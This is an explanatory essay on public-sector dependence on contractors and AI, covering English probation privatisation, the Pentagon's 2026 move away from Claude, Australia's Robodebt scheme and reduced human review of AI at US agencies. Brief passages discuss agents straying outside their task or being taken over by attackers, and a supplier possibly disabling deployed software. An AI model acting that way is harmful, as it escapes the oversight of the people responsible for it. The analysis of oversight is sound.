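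Thirty-five self-governing public trusts ran probation in England and Wales until 2014, when the Ministry of Justice dissolved them. It assigned higher-risk offenders to a new public body, the National Probation Service, and low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies. In February 2015 it transferred these companies to eight owners, most of them private, under contracts that were to run until 2021–22.

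The ministry was in a hurry, and according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), it cut short or abandoned its pilots and did not properly understand how the trusts worked before it abolished them. This ignorance therefore predated contracting out, but contracting out made it matter more. The ministry left many of the methods to the companies and tied part of their pay to reductions in reoffending. But reoffending figures take two years to produce, and reoffending also depends on housing, jobs and drug treatment, so no one could work out how much credit a company deserved.

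The finances failed first. The ministry had modelled a 2 percent fall in paid work, but within two years the companies had 16 to 48 percent less than expected. It had also assumed that 20 percent of the companies' costs were fixed, but they reported 77 percent. The companies had expected a combined profit of £269 million over the life of the contracts, but by March 2018 they were forecasting a loss of £294 million. They invested less than they had promised, and many offenders had contact with their supervisors only by telephone.

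### The ministry could see the failure but not stop it

The ministry had information about all of this. By September 2018 the companies were meeting an average of 9 of their 17 quarterly targets, while the public service was meeting 16 of 17. HM Prison and Probation Service, the ministry's agency for prisons and probation, found that practice mostly or fully met its standards in 5 of 37 audits of the companies, compared with 16 of 26 audits of the public service. In 2018–19 the independent HM Inspectorate of Probation gave eight of every ten companies it inspected its lowest rating for how they carried out supervision (*The Transforming Rehabilitation model for probation service is irredeemably flawed*).

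The ministry lacked leverage over the companies. It later judged that its contracts did not adequately describe five high-risk parts of the work, including contact with offenders and the supervision of staff, which made it hard to penalise a company for doing those parts badly. The Coast Guard had been in much the same position with Deepwater.

The difference in performance between the companies and the public service is the best evidence on the effects of privatisation, because both operated in the same years under the same ministry. The comparison is imperfect because the two supervised different offenders, and only the companies' income depended on how much work the courts sent them. A public body might also have done badly if its budget had fallen as far short of its plans.

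It is harder to say what caused the damage to the workforce. Dame Glenys Stacey, then chief inspector, told the government in March 2019 that there had been "a deplorable diminution of the probation profession", which she blamed largely on commerce and on contracts that treated probation as a series of transactions. But the public half was also short of the equivalent of 936 full-time workers in August 2018, even with 1,103 temporary staff. The split itself, and a decision to supervise everyone leaving prison after a sentence of less than a year, had added to the strain on both halves. The number of people under supervision rose by 37,000, or 17 percent, between January 2015 and September 2018.

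The Ministry of Justice does not publish workforce data for the companies, according to its *Probation data*, so no one outside the ministry can count how many experienced officers they lost. This is itself a loss of oversight, because a government needs to know who is leaving a profession to tell whether its contractors are depleting it.

### Getting out

In July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end the contracts 14 months early. Changing and then terminating them cost at least £467 million more than their original terms required, although the total of up to £2.3 billion was well below the £3.7 billion the ministry had first expected to pay. At that stage the ministry still meant to hire new companies, and it worried about how hard it would be to take the work in-house if several companies failed together. Working Links, which owned three of the companies, collapsed in February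 2019, and the ministry moved their staff and services to another contractor.

The government then dropped its plan to hire new companies. In late June 2021, more than 7,000 of the companies' staff joined the public service, and a single Probation Service became responsible for offenders at every level of risk. The reversal took just under three years from announcement to takeover. The government did not have to recover any secret technology, and the staff who knew the cases moved with them. But regaining legal control is not the same as regaining capacity.

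The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) shows what happened next.

| Measure | Around reunification | Later | Why the comparison is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified probation officers (full-time equivalent) | 4,457 (June 2021) | 5,636 (March 2025) | The number the service needed also rose |
| Officers with four years' service or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) | Any recruitment drive raises this share |
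| Community cases with a high or very high risk of serious harm | 12% (June 2021) | 22% (December 2024) | The figures have not been through full quality checks |
| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (2021–22) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) | The agency added and changed targets |
| Supervised adults who reoffended | 31% (April–June 2021) | 36% (July–September 2023) | The pandemic had lowered the earlier rate |

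Inspectors also found that staff adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28 percent of cases in 2024. In 2018–19, when companies still supervised most offenders, the figure for the same regions was 60 percent. The inspectorate changed its methods between those years, so the true fall may be smaller. But the agency's own audits in 2023–24 also found that 38 percent of plans for managing risk failed in significant ways.

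### What the pandemic and the prisons explain

The pandemic accounts for some of the decline. In March 2020 the service closed its offices, replaced home visits with telephone calls and suspended unpaid work, the community labour that courts impose as punishment. The resulting backlog helps explain why only 63 percent of offenders finished their unpaid work within a year in 2024–25, against a target of 75 percent. The pandemic is a less convincing explanation for weak risk assessments four years later.

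Prison overcrowding also added to the Probation Service's work. Between October 2023 and June 2024 the government released more than 13,325 prisoners early to free up space, and at first gave the service no extra resources to supervise them. Another early release scheme followed in September 2024. But the share of high-risk cases had already reached 17 percent by September 2023, so about half of its rise came before these schemes. The auditors suggest that changes in the crimes people commit and fewer community sentences may have contributed to the rise.

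Only qualified probation officers may handle high-risk cases. The number of these cases per officer rose from about four in June 2021 to about seven in December 2024. A service that had never outsourced its work would also have struggled with that increase.

The reorganisations of 2014 and 2021 themselves did harm. The auditors attribute the workforce's inexperience partly to the 2021 merger and partly to the 2014 reforms, which drove out qualified and experienced staff. Change continued after the merger. In 2023–24 the agency counted around 100 national proposals to alter probation procedures, and it estimated that an officer would need a week to read the accompanying guidance.

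Some of the trouble was misjudgement by the public managers, since employing the people who do a job evidently does not guarantee that managers understand it. In 2024 the agency discovered that it had underestimated the staff it needed to supervise offenders by about a third, or 5,400 people, and that it had been working with roughly half the staff required. It found this out by asking front-line staff how long their tasks took, which it began to do systematically only after reunification.

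Comparing Wales with England gives a rough check on the effect of privatisation, because over 300 Welsh staff moved from the companies to the public service in late 2019, about 18 months before staff in England did. Between January 2022 and April 2024, Welsh officers worked at 104 percent of their measured capacity on average, compared with 118 percent nationally and 126 percent in London. The earlier return may have helped, but Wales may also find it easier than London to recruit. London already had the worst vacancies in the public half of the service in 2018.

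Privatisation probably explains much of the poor supervision before 2021 and some of the shortage of experience since. It does not explain most of the deterioration after the companies left. Returning probation to public control ended a bad set of contracts but did not restore the service, and it is unclear whether it caused the later decline.

### Recruits are not yet officers

The agency met its recruitment targets for trainee officers every year up to 2024–25, and total staffing grew by 20 percent between June 2021 and March 2025. By June 2026 the service had the equivalent of 22,133 full-time staff, 6.3 percent more than a year before, according to HM Prison and Probation Service (2026).

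Qualified officers have been much harder to produce. Training takes up to 27 months, during which trainees cannot carry an officer's workload. In March 2025 the service was 1,479 officers short of its target, a vacancy rate of 21 percent, up from 14 percent in September 2021. Webster reports that the shortfall had grown to 1,555 six months later. The targets were also too low, because the agency had set them partly by what it could afford.

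The share of inexperienced officers rose mostly because there were more of them, not because experienced officers left. Applying the shares in the table to the number of officers gives roughly 3,200 with more than four years' service in 2021 and 3,500 in 2025. The number with less experience rose from about 1,250 to 2,140. These figures are rough because the 2021 share predates the arrival of the companies' staff. They suggest that the number of experienced officers did not fall, while the number who needed to learn from them grew by about 70 percent.

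This got worse as more staff left. The share leaving each year rose from 6.2 percent in March 2021 to 9.3 percent in March 2025, and sickness absence rose too. Overstretched staff told the auditors they had less time to train and fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues. A shortage of skilled people can therefore prolong itself, because the same people have to handle the hardest cases and teach newcomers.

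A town that takes back its rubbish collection can hire drivers from haulage firms, and a highway department can recruit engineers from private companies. The probation service has no comparable industry to recruit from once the contractors have gone. Apart from former officers it can persuade to return, it has to train its own experts, and it cannot train them faster by spending more on each trainee.

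Recruiting more officers may not be enough. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2025) reported that the agency's leaders increasingly recognised that new officers alone would not improve the quality of supervision. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026), published that September, praised committed leaders and reported early signs of improvement, but found that many middle managers, as well as front-line staff, were inexperienced. This inexperience and the pace of change had led people to rely too much on procedure at the expense of judgement, and their managers did not always catch the mistakes. Inexperienced managers are also a weak safeguard when they review work done by contractors or AI.

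The agency has responded partly by supervising offenders less. Since April 2024, officers have generally stopped seeing offenders, except the most dangerous, in the last third of their time on licence (the part of a prison sentence served in the community). A year later the agency began ending supervision of some lower-risk offenders after 16 weeks. It wants to cut workloads by a quarter overall, and has developed an AI tool that transcribes conversations to reduce paperwork. It does not yet know how the lighter supervision affects public safety.

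The service still contracts out some narrower work, with better results. It has awarded 138 contracts, mainly to charities, for help with matters such as housing, debt and addiction. By October 2024 all but the housing contracts met their timeliness targets, and audits of the 22 largest showed some improvement in quality. However, suppliers reported that a third of completed referrals had not fully achieved their aim, and the agency does not check every success they claim. Public officers remain responsible for each offender and decide whom to refer, so when money ran short in 2024, the agency could let its employment and training contracts lapse without losing its ability to supervise offenders.

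The government plans to recruit 1,300 trainee probation officers in 2026–27, in addition to the 2,300 it has promised since 2024, according to Civil Service World's *Probation Service launches trainee officer recruitment drive* (2026). Someone who starts training in early 2027 may not qualify until the spring of 2029, almost eight years after the government took the service back.

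## The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to end its arrangement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, early and move the work elsewhere. Britain's Ministry of Justice had left its probation companies in much the same way. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic only about seven months earlier, but Claude was already hard to remove.

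### From contract to ban

The July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million, and three other AI companies won contracts at the same time, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. But Claude was the first model approved for the military's classified networks. Reuters reported in March 2026, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that staff adopted it quickly and used it for tasks such as searching large collections of data and writing software.

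Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a guide to the later appeals court opinion, describes how the dispute developed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on February 26. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that he also promised to help the department move smoothly to another provider if it decided to leave.

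The Pentagon mainly argued that the law should determine what the military may do, and that a private company should not set further limits. It also doubted that it could rely on Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president on January 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

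Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It considered its two restrictions ordinary contract terms that the Pentagon was free to reject by buying elsewhere, and saw what followed as punishment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, emails released by a court show that the two sides were arguing about these restrictions, not the Pentagon's access to Claude.

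The government imposed the ban in stages, so accounts of it give different dates. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth announced online that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, Anthropic received it on March 4, and the Pentagon confirmed it publicly on March 5. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

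The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, take the six-month phase-out as a sign that the government did not consider Claude an urgent danger. They add that if it had been one, the government would have struggled to respond. The second point holds whatever the government's motives were, since a buyer that needs six months to remove a product has little protection if that product suddenly fails.

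### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

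The other designation rested on a 2018 law about security risks in federal purchasing, which defines such risks more broadly. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the law does not require bad motives, and did not think Anthropic had any. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot avoid new versions because it cannot use AI "trapped in amber".

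Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The designation under the 2018 law remains in effect until a court rules otherwise.

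The lawsuits are about how far the government may go in penalising a supplier. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, so the obstacles to stopping were practical.

### What tied the military to Claude

Software needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If that were true of every system that used Claude, the Pentagon could not have met its deadline.

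Another obstacle was the Maven Smart System, a platform the data company Palantir supplies for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). To remove Claude, Palantir had to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software. Such a change also requires testing, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

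Some staff had also used Claude to build agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to sift through large amounts of data. They would lose these agents if they moved to another company's. An agent may be the product of months of trial and error by someone who knows the data. HMRC's old tax systems held similar knowledge, but it had been built up over decades and on a much larger scale.

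Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to switch fully to another company or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. These delays don't show that the agencies and contractors could not manage without Claude, because officials who expect a policy to change have good reason to put off replacing any product when the work is expensive.

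Many users also preferred Claude. One contractor complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These sources spoke anonymously while the ban was new, and some of them had worked hard to persuade military users to try AI at all. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. But he had led the fight against Anthropic and wanted the move to look like a success, and neither his account nor the earlier one measures how well the models did the work.

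Claude also ran inside products that the government bought from other companies, including Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, so an agency could depend on it without a contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon therefore ordered its contractors to report where they used Anthropic's products. Goodwin and Salem point out that nobody can reliably identify code written with Claude Code after the fact, so nobody can prove that all of it has been removed. But finished code runs without Claude and gives Anthropic no leverage over the Pentagon, so leftover code would matter mainly to someone who feared that it contained hidden faults.

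### How far the withdrawal got

Parts of the military moved quickly. On March 20, two weeks after the removal order, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, that the Marines would use Maven without Claude. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, including all of Maven "months ago", and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

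By Michael's own estimate, the department had narrowly missed its 180-day limit. It had still moved far faster than Saunders's estimate implied. Replacing one model with another inside an existing system may be simpler than the replacements Saunders had in mind, or the Pentagon may have hurried its security approvals, in which case some of the consequences could appear later.

Toh and Mullins (2026) were more doubtful, writing in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the two news reports they cite for the struggle date from March. Michael's figures are more recent, but they come from an interested party and show only how much work had moved, not the cost or how well the new models performed.

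If Michael is roughly right, the case is evidence against the last steps of the suspected chain, in which a dependent buyer cannot change supplier. Returning probation to public control took nearly three years, and HMRC still relies on Capgemini for some systems more than two decades after hiring it. But the Pentagon had unusual advantages. Several companies offered comparable models and wanted the work. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The Pentagon could also order its contractors to remove Claude from their own products, which few customers can do.

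A few tasks went back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, where they had previously asked Claude. The official considered this wasteful, but it shows that staff could still do at least some of the work manually. This is unsurprising, because the contract was less than a year old and most of the staff had probably done the same job without AI. The official described only one fairly simple kind of task, so the account does not show that people could have taken over everything Claude did in Maven. After ten years of relying on AI, an office might have few people who had ever done such a search themselves.

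### What several suppliers can fix

The Pentagon responded by using models from several companies. Michael said that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any company might fall behind its competitors. With a second model, the Pentagon can drop a supplier that raises its prices, forbids a use or lets its model get worse.

The Pentagon had contracts with four AI companies in July 2025 but still came to depend on one of them for classified work. It lacked a second model that had security approval and that staff already used. Many American towns solve the same problem by keeping their own crews alongside a contractor's. To protect itself in the same way from AI suppliers, an agency would have to pay for spare capacity and build its agents and workflows to run on more than one model.

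Several suppliers may also refuse the same thing. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, but soon added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under pressure from inside and outside the company. Even so, the new agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models, according to Toh and Mullins.

Goodwin and Salem find it worrying that a company's resolve, rather than a law, kept the military from using fully autonomous weapons. They also fear that AI will replace the career officials who might recognise and resist an unlawful order, much as Kulveit and colleagues worry about armies without soldiers who can refuse. Goodwin and Salem would like Congress to set the limits. A law would bind every supplier, so the government could change companies without changing what it is allowed to do.

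Having more suppliers does not reduce an agency's dependence on AI in general, and may increase it. An agency that can always switch to another model never has to find out whether its staff could manage without one. The Pentagon withdrew from Claude mostly by adopting other AI systems, so the case is much weaker evidence about whether it could stop using AI than about whether it could change suppliers.

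The Pentagon's use of AI has meanwhile spread. Nextgov reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil cannot run agents or work inside an email inbox. That is one person's impression, but people who believe it will be reluctant to go back to working by hand.

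To limit this kind of dependence, an agency would have to keep enough people who can do the work themselves, give them regular practice, and have enough staff to review what the AI produces. Contracts with OpenAI and Google don't meet any of these needs.

### Who owns Maven

A government can also depend on a system because it does not own the software or control the data inside it. The clearest example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to get AI companies to help it find targets and produce other battlefield intelligence. Google, its main partner, withdrew a year later after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir soon took over the contract. The Pentagon was able to replace Google, but with another company rather than a system of its own.

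The resulting Maven Smart System holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open internet, and its AI tools turn that data into targeting recommendations. Toh and Mullins report that taxpayers paid for its development but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Reuters put the potential value of Palantir's Maven contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies at more than $1 billion.

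The dispute with Anthropic shows the difference between depending on a model and depending on the platform around it. Claude was one component of Maven, and Palantir could replace it with another company's model within months. If the Pentagon fell out with Palantir, it would have to replace the software that connects the data, the models and the people who choose targets. Agreements with several AI companies would do little to reduce this dependence, because their models would all run inside Palantir's platform. They might even strengthen Palantir's position, since it would be the company that knew how to fit each new model into Maven.

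The remedy here is to own the software, or at least to have firm rights to use it and take the data elsewhere. The Coast Guard reached the same conclusion about the software in Deepwater's command system. These rights are useful only if the agency has people who can exercise them, so Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially its data systems, while still buying commercial technology. Goodwin and Salem go further. They want civil servants to develop the AI tools the government needs without depending on private companies' models. That would be far more expensive, and a government that struggles to recruit ordinary software engineers would have to compete with AI companies for some of the best-paid people in the industry.

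### Britain's American models and Microsoft's free upgrades

Britain depends on foreign companies for much the same technology. The Cabinet Office has disclosed that ten of its eleven AI tools rely on American models. If several companies supply those models, the Cabinet Office may be reasonably safe from a dispute with any one of them, but less safe from a US government decision that affected them all, such as an export restriction. The United States can at least order its own AI companies' contractors to cooperate with a withdrawal, whereas Britain has much less authority over firms based abroad.

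The investigative news organisation ProPublica has described how an agency can become dependent on a supplier without deciding to. It found that Microsoft gave US federal agencies free upgrades to its security software for a limited period. Once an agency had installed the upgrades and trained its staff, it had to either pay for them or go through another disruptive change. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent government request to improve security. The upgrades may well have improved security, but a free trial can weaken a buyer's bargaining power if the buyer never works out how hard it would be to leave.

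ProPublica also found that companies that sell cloud computing to the government pay the outside assessors who check the security of their products. An assessor who finds too many faults may lose the client. The firm that ran background checks for the US government had a similar incentive, because it earned more when it approved more people. Having several suppliers does not solve this problem if they all pay their own assessors. The government needs assessors who answer to it, or enough experts on its own staff to tell when an assessment is too generous.

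## Robodebt and human review of automated decisions

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, some of its staff went back to searching data by hand. Australia's welfare agency also had staff who could do their work without automation, but in 2016 it largely gave that work to a computer, which searched for people the agency might have overpaid and calculated what they owed. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

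### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the amount determines their benefit for that fortnight. The tax office has a different record, because employers tell it what they paid each person over a period that may be given only as the whole financial year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the inquiry's overview, describes how Robodebt compared the two records. If they didn't match, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

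Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and then receives a benefit for the other half while earning nothing. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully declared no income while on benefit, but the system calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of those 13 fortnights.

If we assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, each payment appears to have been A$450 too high, for a total of A$5,850. The department often added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

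The same calculation would be right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, and the annual figure doesn't distinguish the two people. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the calculation would find no debt in the example. Averaging is therefore least reliable for people with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that students are a particular problem for averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

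### From investigation to automatic demand

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's and selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, a mismatch alone was enough to create a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

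The government planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. After the online system opened fully in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as staff had previously reviewed in a year. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and managers told compliance officers to send people back to the website.

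In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it could expect most reviews to end in a debt based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people reviewed, or 99,404, had such a debt. Some had never seen the notice because the department wrote to an old address. Others logged in and confirmed the employer's total, which was correct, without any warning that the system would average it.

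Staff who did handle cases had little power to correct them. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes a summary of a whistleblower's complaints from January 2017. The summary listed five kinds of error, such as counting the same income twice, and alleged that officers "are not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence people had already provided. A media statement called the claims incorrect, but the department also introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

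The department did not avoid the labour costs, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts and through labour hire to deal with enquiries. A later government tried to replace outside staff of this kind with public servants. The department also hired PwC to help fix the scheme's clumsier parts, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

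### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the ministry responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ministry's officers while they prepared the proposal.

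The second big chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had begun examining whether the scheme was lawful. The ministry gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging without citing any law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the process had changed since then.

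In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme followed the law, and ministers relied on his report to answer critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had corruptly misled him. It cleared the other four people the inquiry had referred to it, and concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute the two it had found corrupt.

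Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a more authoritative ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft opinion for the ministry that averaging was not permissible. The ministry neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it.

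Robodebt officials removed the routine human check while staff still had the skill to do it, and then disregarded the people who had that skill. The ministry's lawyers understood the fault before the scheme began, and front-line staff recognised it soon after. Robodebt therefore does not fit the suspected sequence, in which staff forget how to do the work and then cannot check it.

### How outsiders stopped it

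In 2019 two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, the government's lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt. The department recalculated the debt from other evidence as zero, hoping to end the case without risking a ruling against averaging. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data was not enough to establish a debt without evidence of a steady income.

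On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. It then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged income alone that a debt existed.

The Conversation credits activists, journalists, politicians and the legal aid system with winning a remedy for the victims. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme had survived several official inquiries and many tribunal decisions. Outside scrutiny was evidently necessary, but most of it failed to stop the scheme. The court cases succeeded because they forced the government to defend averaging itself, which it could not do. They also depended on people who had legal help and were willing to sue, and the inquiry asked the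 government to consider this when it next set legal aid funding.

The government said in 2020 that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) reports that a minister put the number of victims at 433,000. The inquiry knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

A first class action settlement paid out A$112 million in 2022. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Reuters (2025) reported that this would be Australia's largest class action payout and would bring the cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include cancelled debts, because the refunds and the two settlements add up to only about A$1.3 billion. The Federal Court approved the second settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New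 robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment of their claim will have to wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, more than eight years after the government stopped averaging with a single announcement.

### A simple rule, and what has changed since

The inquiry described Robodebt, which did not use AI, as "a system of business rules" that could take only the specific actions its designers had defined, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. This simplicity made the fault easy to find. A law professor explained it in an article, which a tribunal member relied on in a decision. An AI system's mistakes might vary from case to case, with no written rule for a critic to challenge. But AI might also have prevented some of the harm by doing some of the checking that the department thought too expensive for people,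 such as reading payslips and writing to employers.

The inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and published rules and algorithms that experts could examine. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government promised only to consider the new law and the audit body.

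An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that "nothing has changed" on these two points. It also claimed that under some newer automated schemes a reviewer can only order the system to assess the person again, so no human makes the final decision. Other reforms have gone further, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has improved how it prepares budget proposals and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

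### Human review after staff cuts

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left his agency without the resources for it. He would rather have AI tools do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

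Rojas attached conditions to this. Each AI agent should have as few privileges and as narrow a role as possible. An agency should let agents run without a person only if it has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has a buffer zone that shields them from outside. It should monitor its networks and tools continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wanted to keep humans in the loop. Phogat said that whoever gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

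Rojas's safeguards would help against an agent that strays outside its task or is taken over by an attacker. They would have done little about Robodebt, which had a narrow role and did what its designers intended, because monitoring a network can't reveal that a debt is wrong. But Rojas works in computer security, where limiting the damage an agent can do may well matter more than reviewing each of its actions.

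The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has lost many of the people who would do such monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI there in June 2025, compared with 10 in 2022, though some of the increase came from listing older systems. Most of the 126 were still in development. The IRS's research group told the auditors that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. The IRS had not identified which AI skills it needed or planned how to fill the gaps, but it agreed to do both.

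The losses were worst among staff who oversaw AI. Briefly's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* reports that three quarters of the AI governance team had left. The procurement office, which handles contracts for AI tools, lost 40 percent of its staff, according to The Washington Times (2026). FedScoop reports that nearly a third of the IT staff counted as lost had moved to other work inside the agency, so the agency's loss of IT staff was smaller than the roughly 40 percent commonly claimed.

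Government cuts, not reliance on AI, caused these losses. After half the team left, the IRS's chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects, so the agency did not simply let its AI run unsupervised. But it now wants AI to make up for some of the missing people. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the IRS cut over a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount hardly changed in 2026 even though it hired more than 4,000 people. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks.

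An agency that is short of staff can gradually come to depend on AI, much as American agencies under staffing caps came to depend on contractors. It adopts AI to make up for the shortage, which also leaves it with too few people to check the AI.

Other governments have planned little for the skills they will need. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 32 of 36 member countries had some strategic direction for digital skills in 2025, but only six had a dedicated strategy. Ten had never assessed their public servants' digital skills. Only nine had compared the costs and benefits of finished digital projects, so most would struggle to tell whether an AI system had delivered what its supplier promised.

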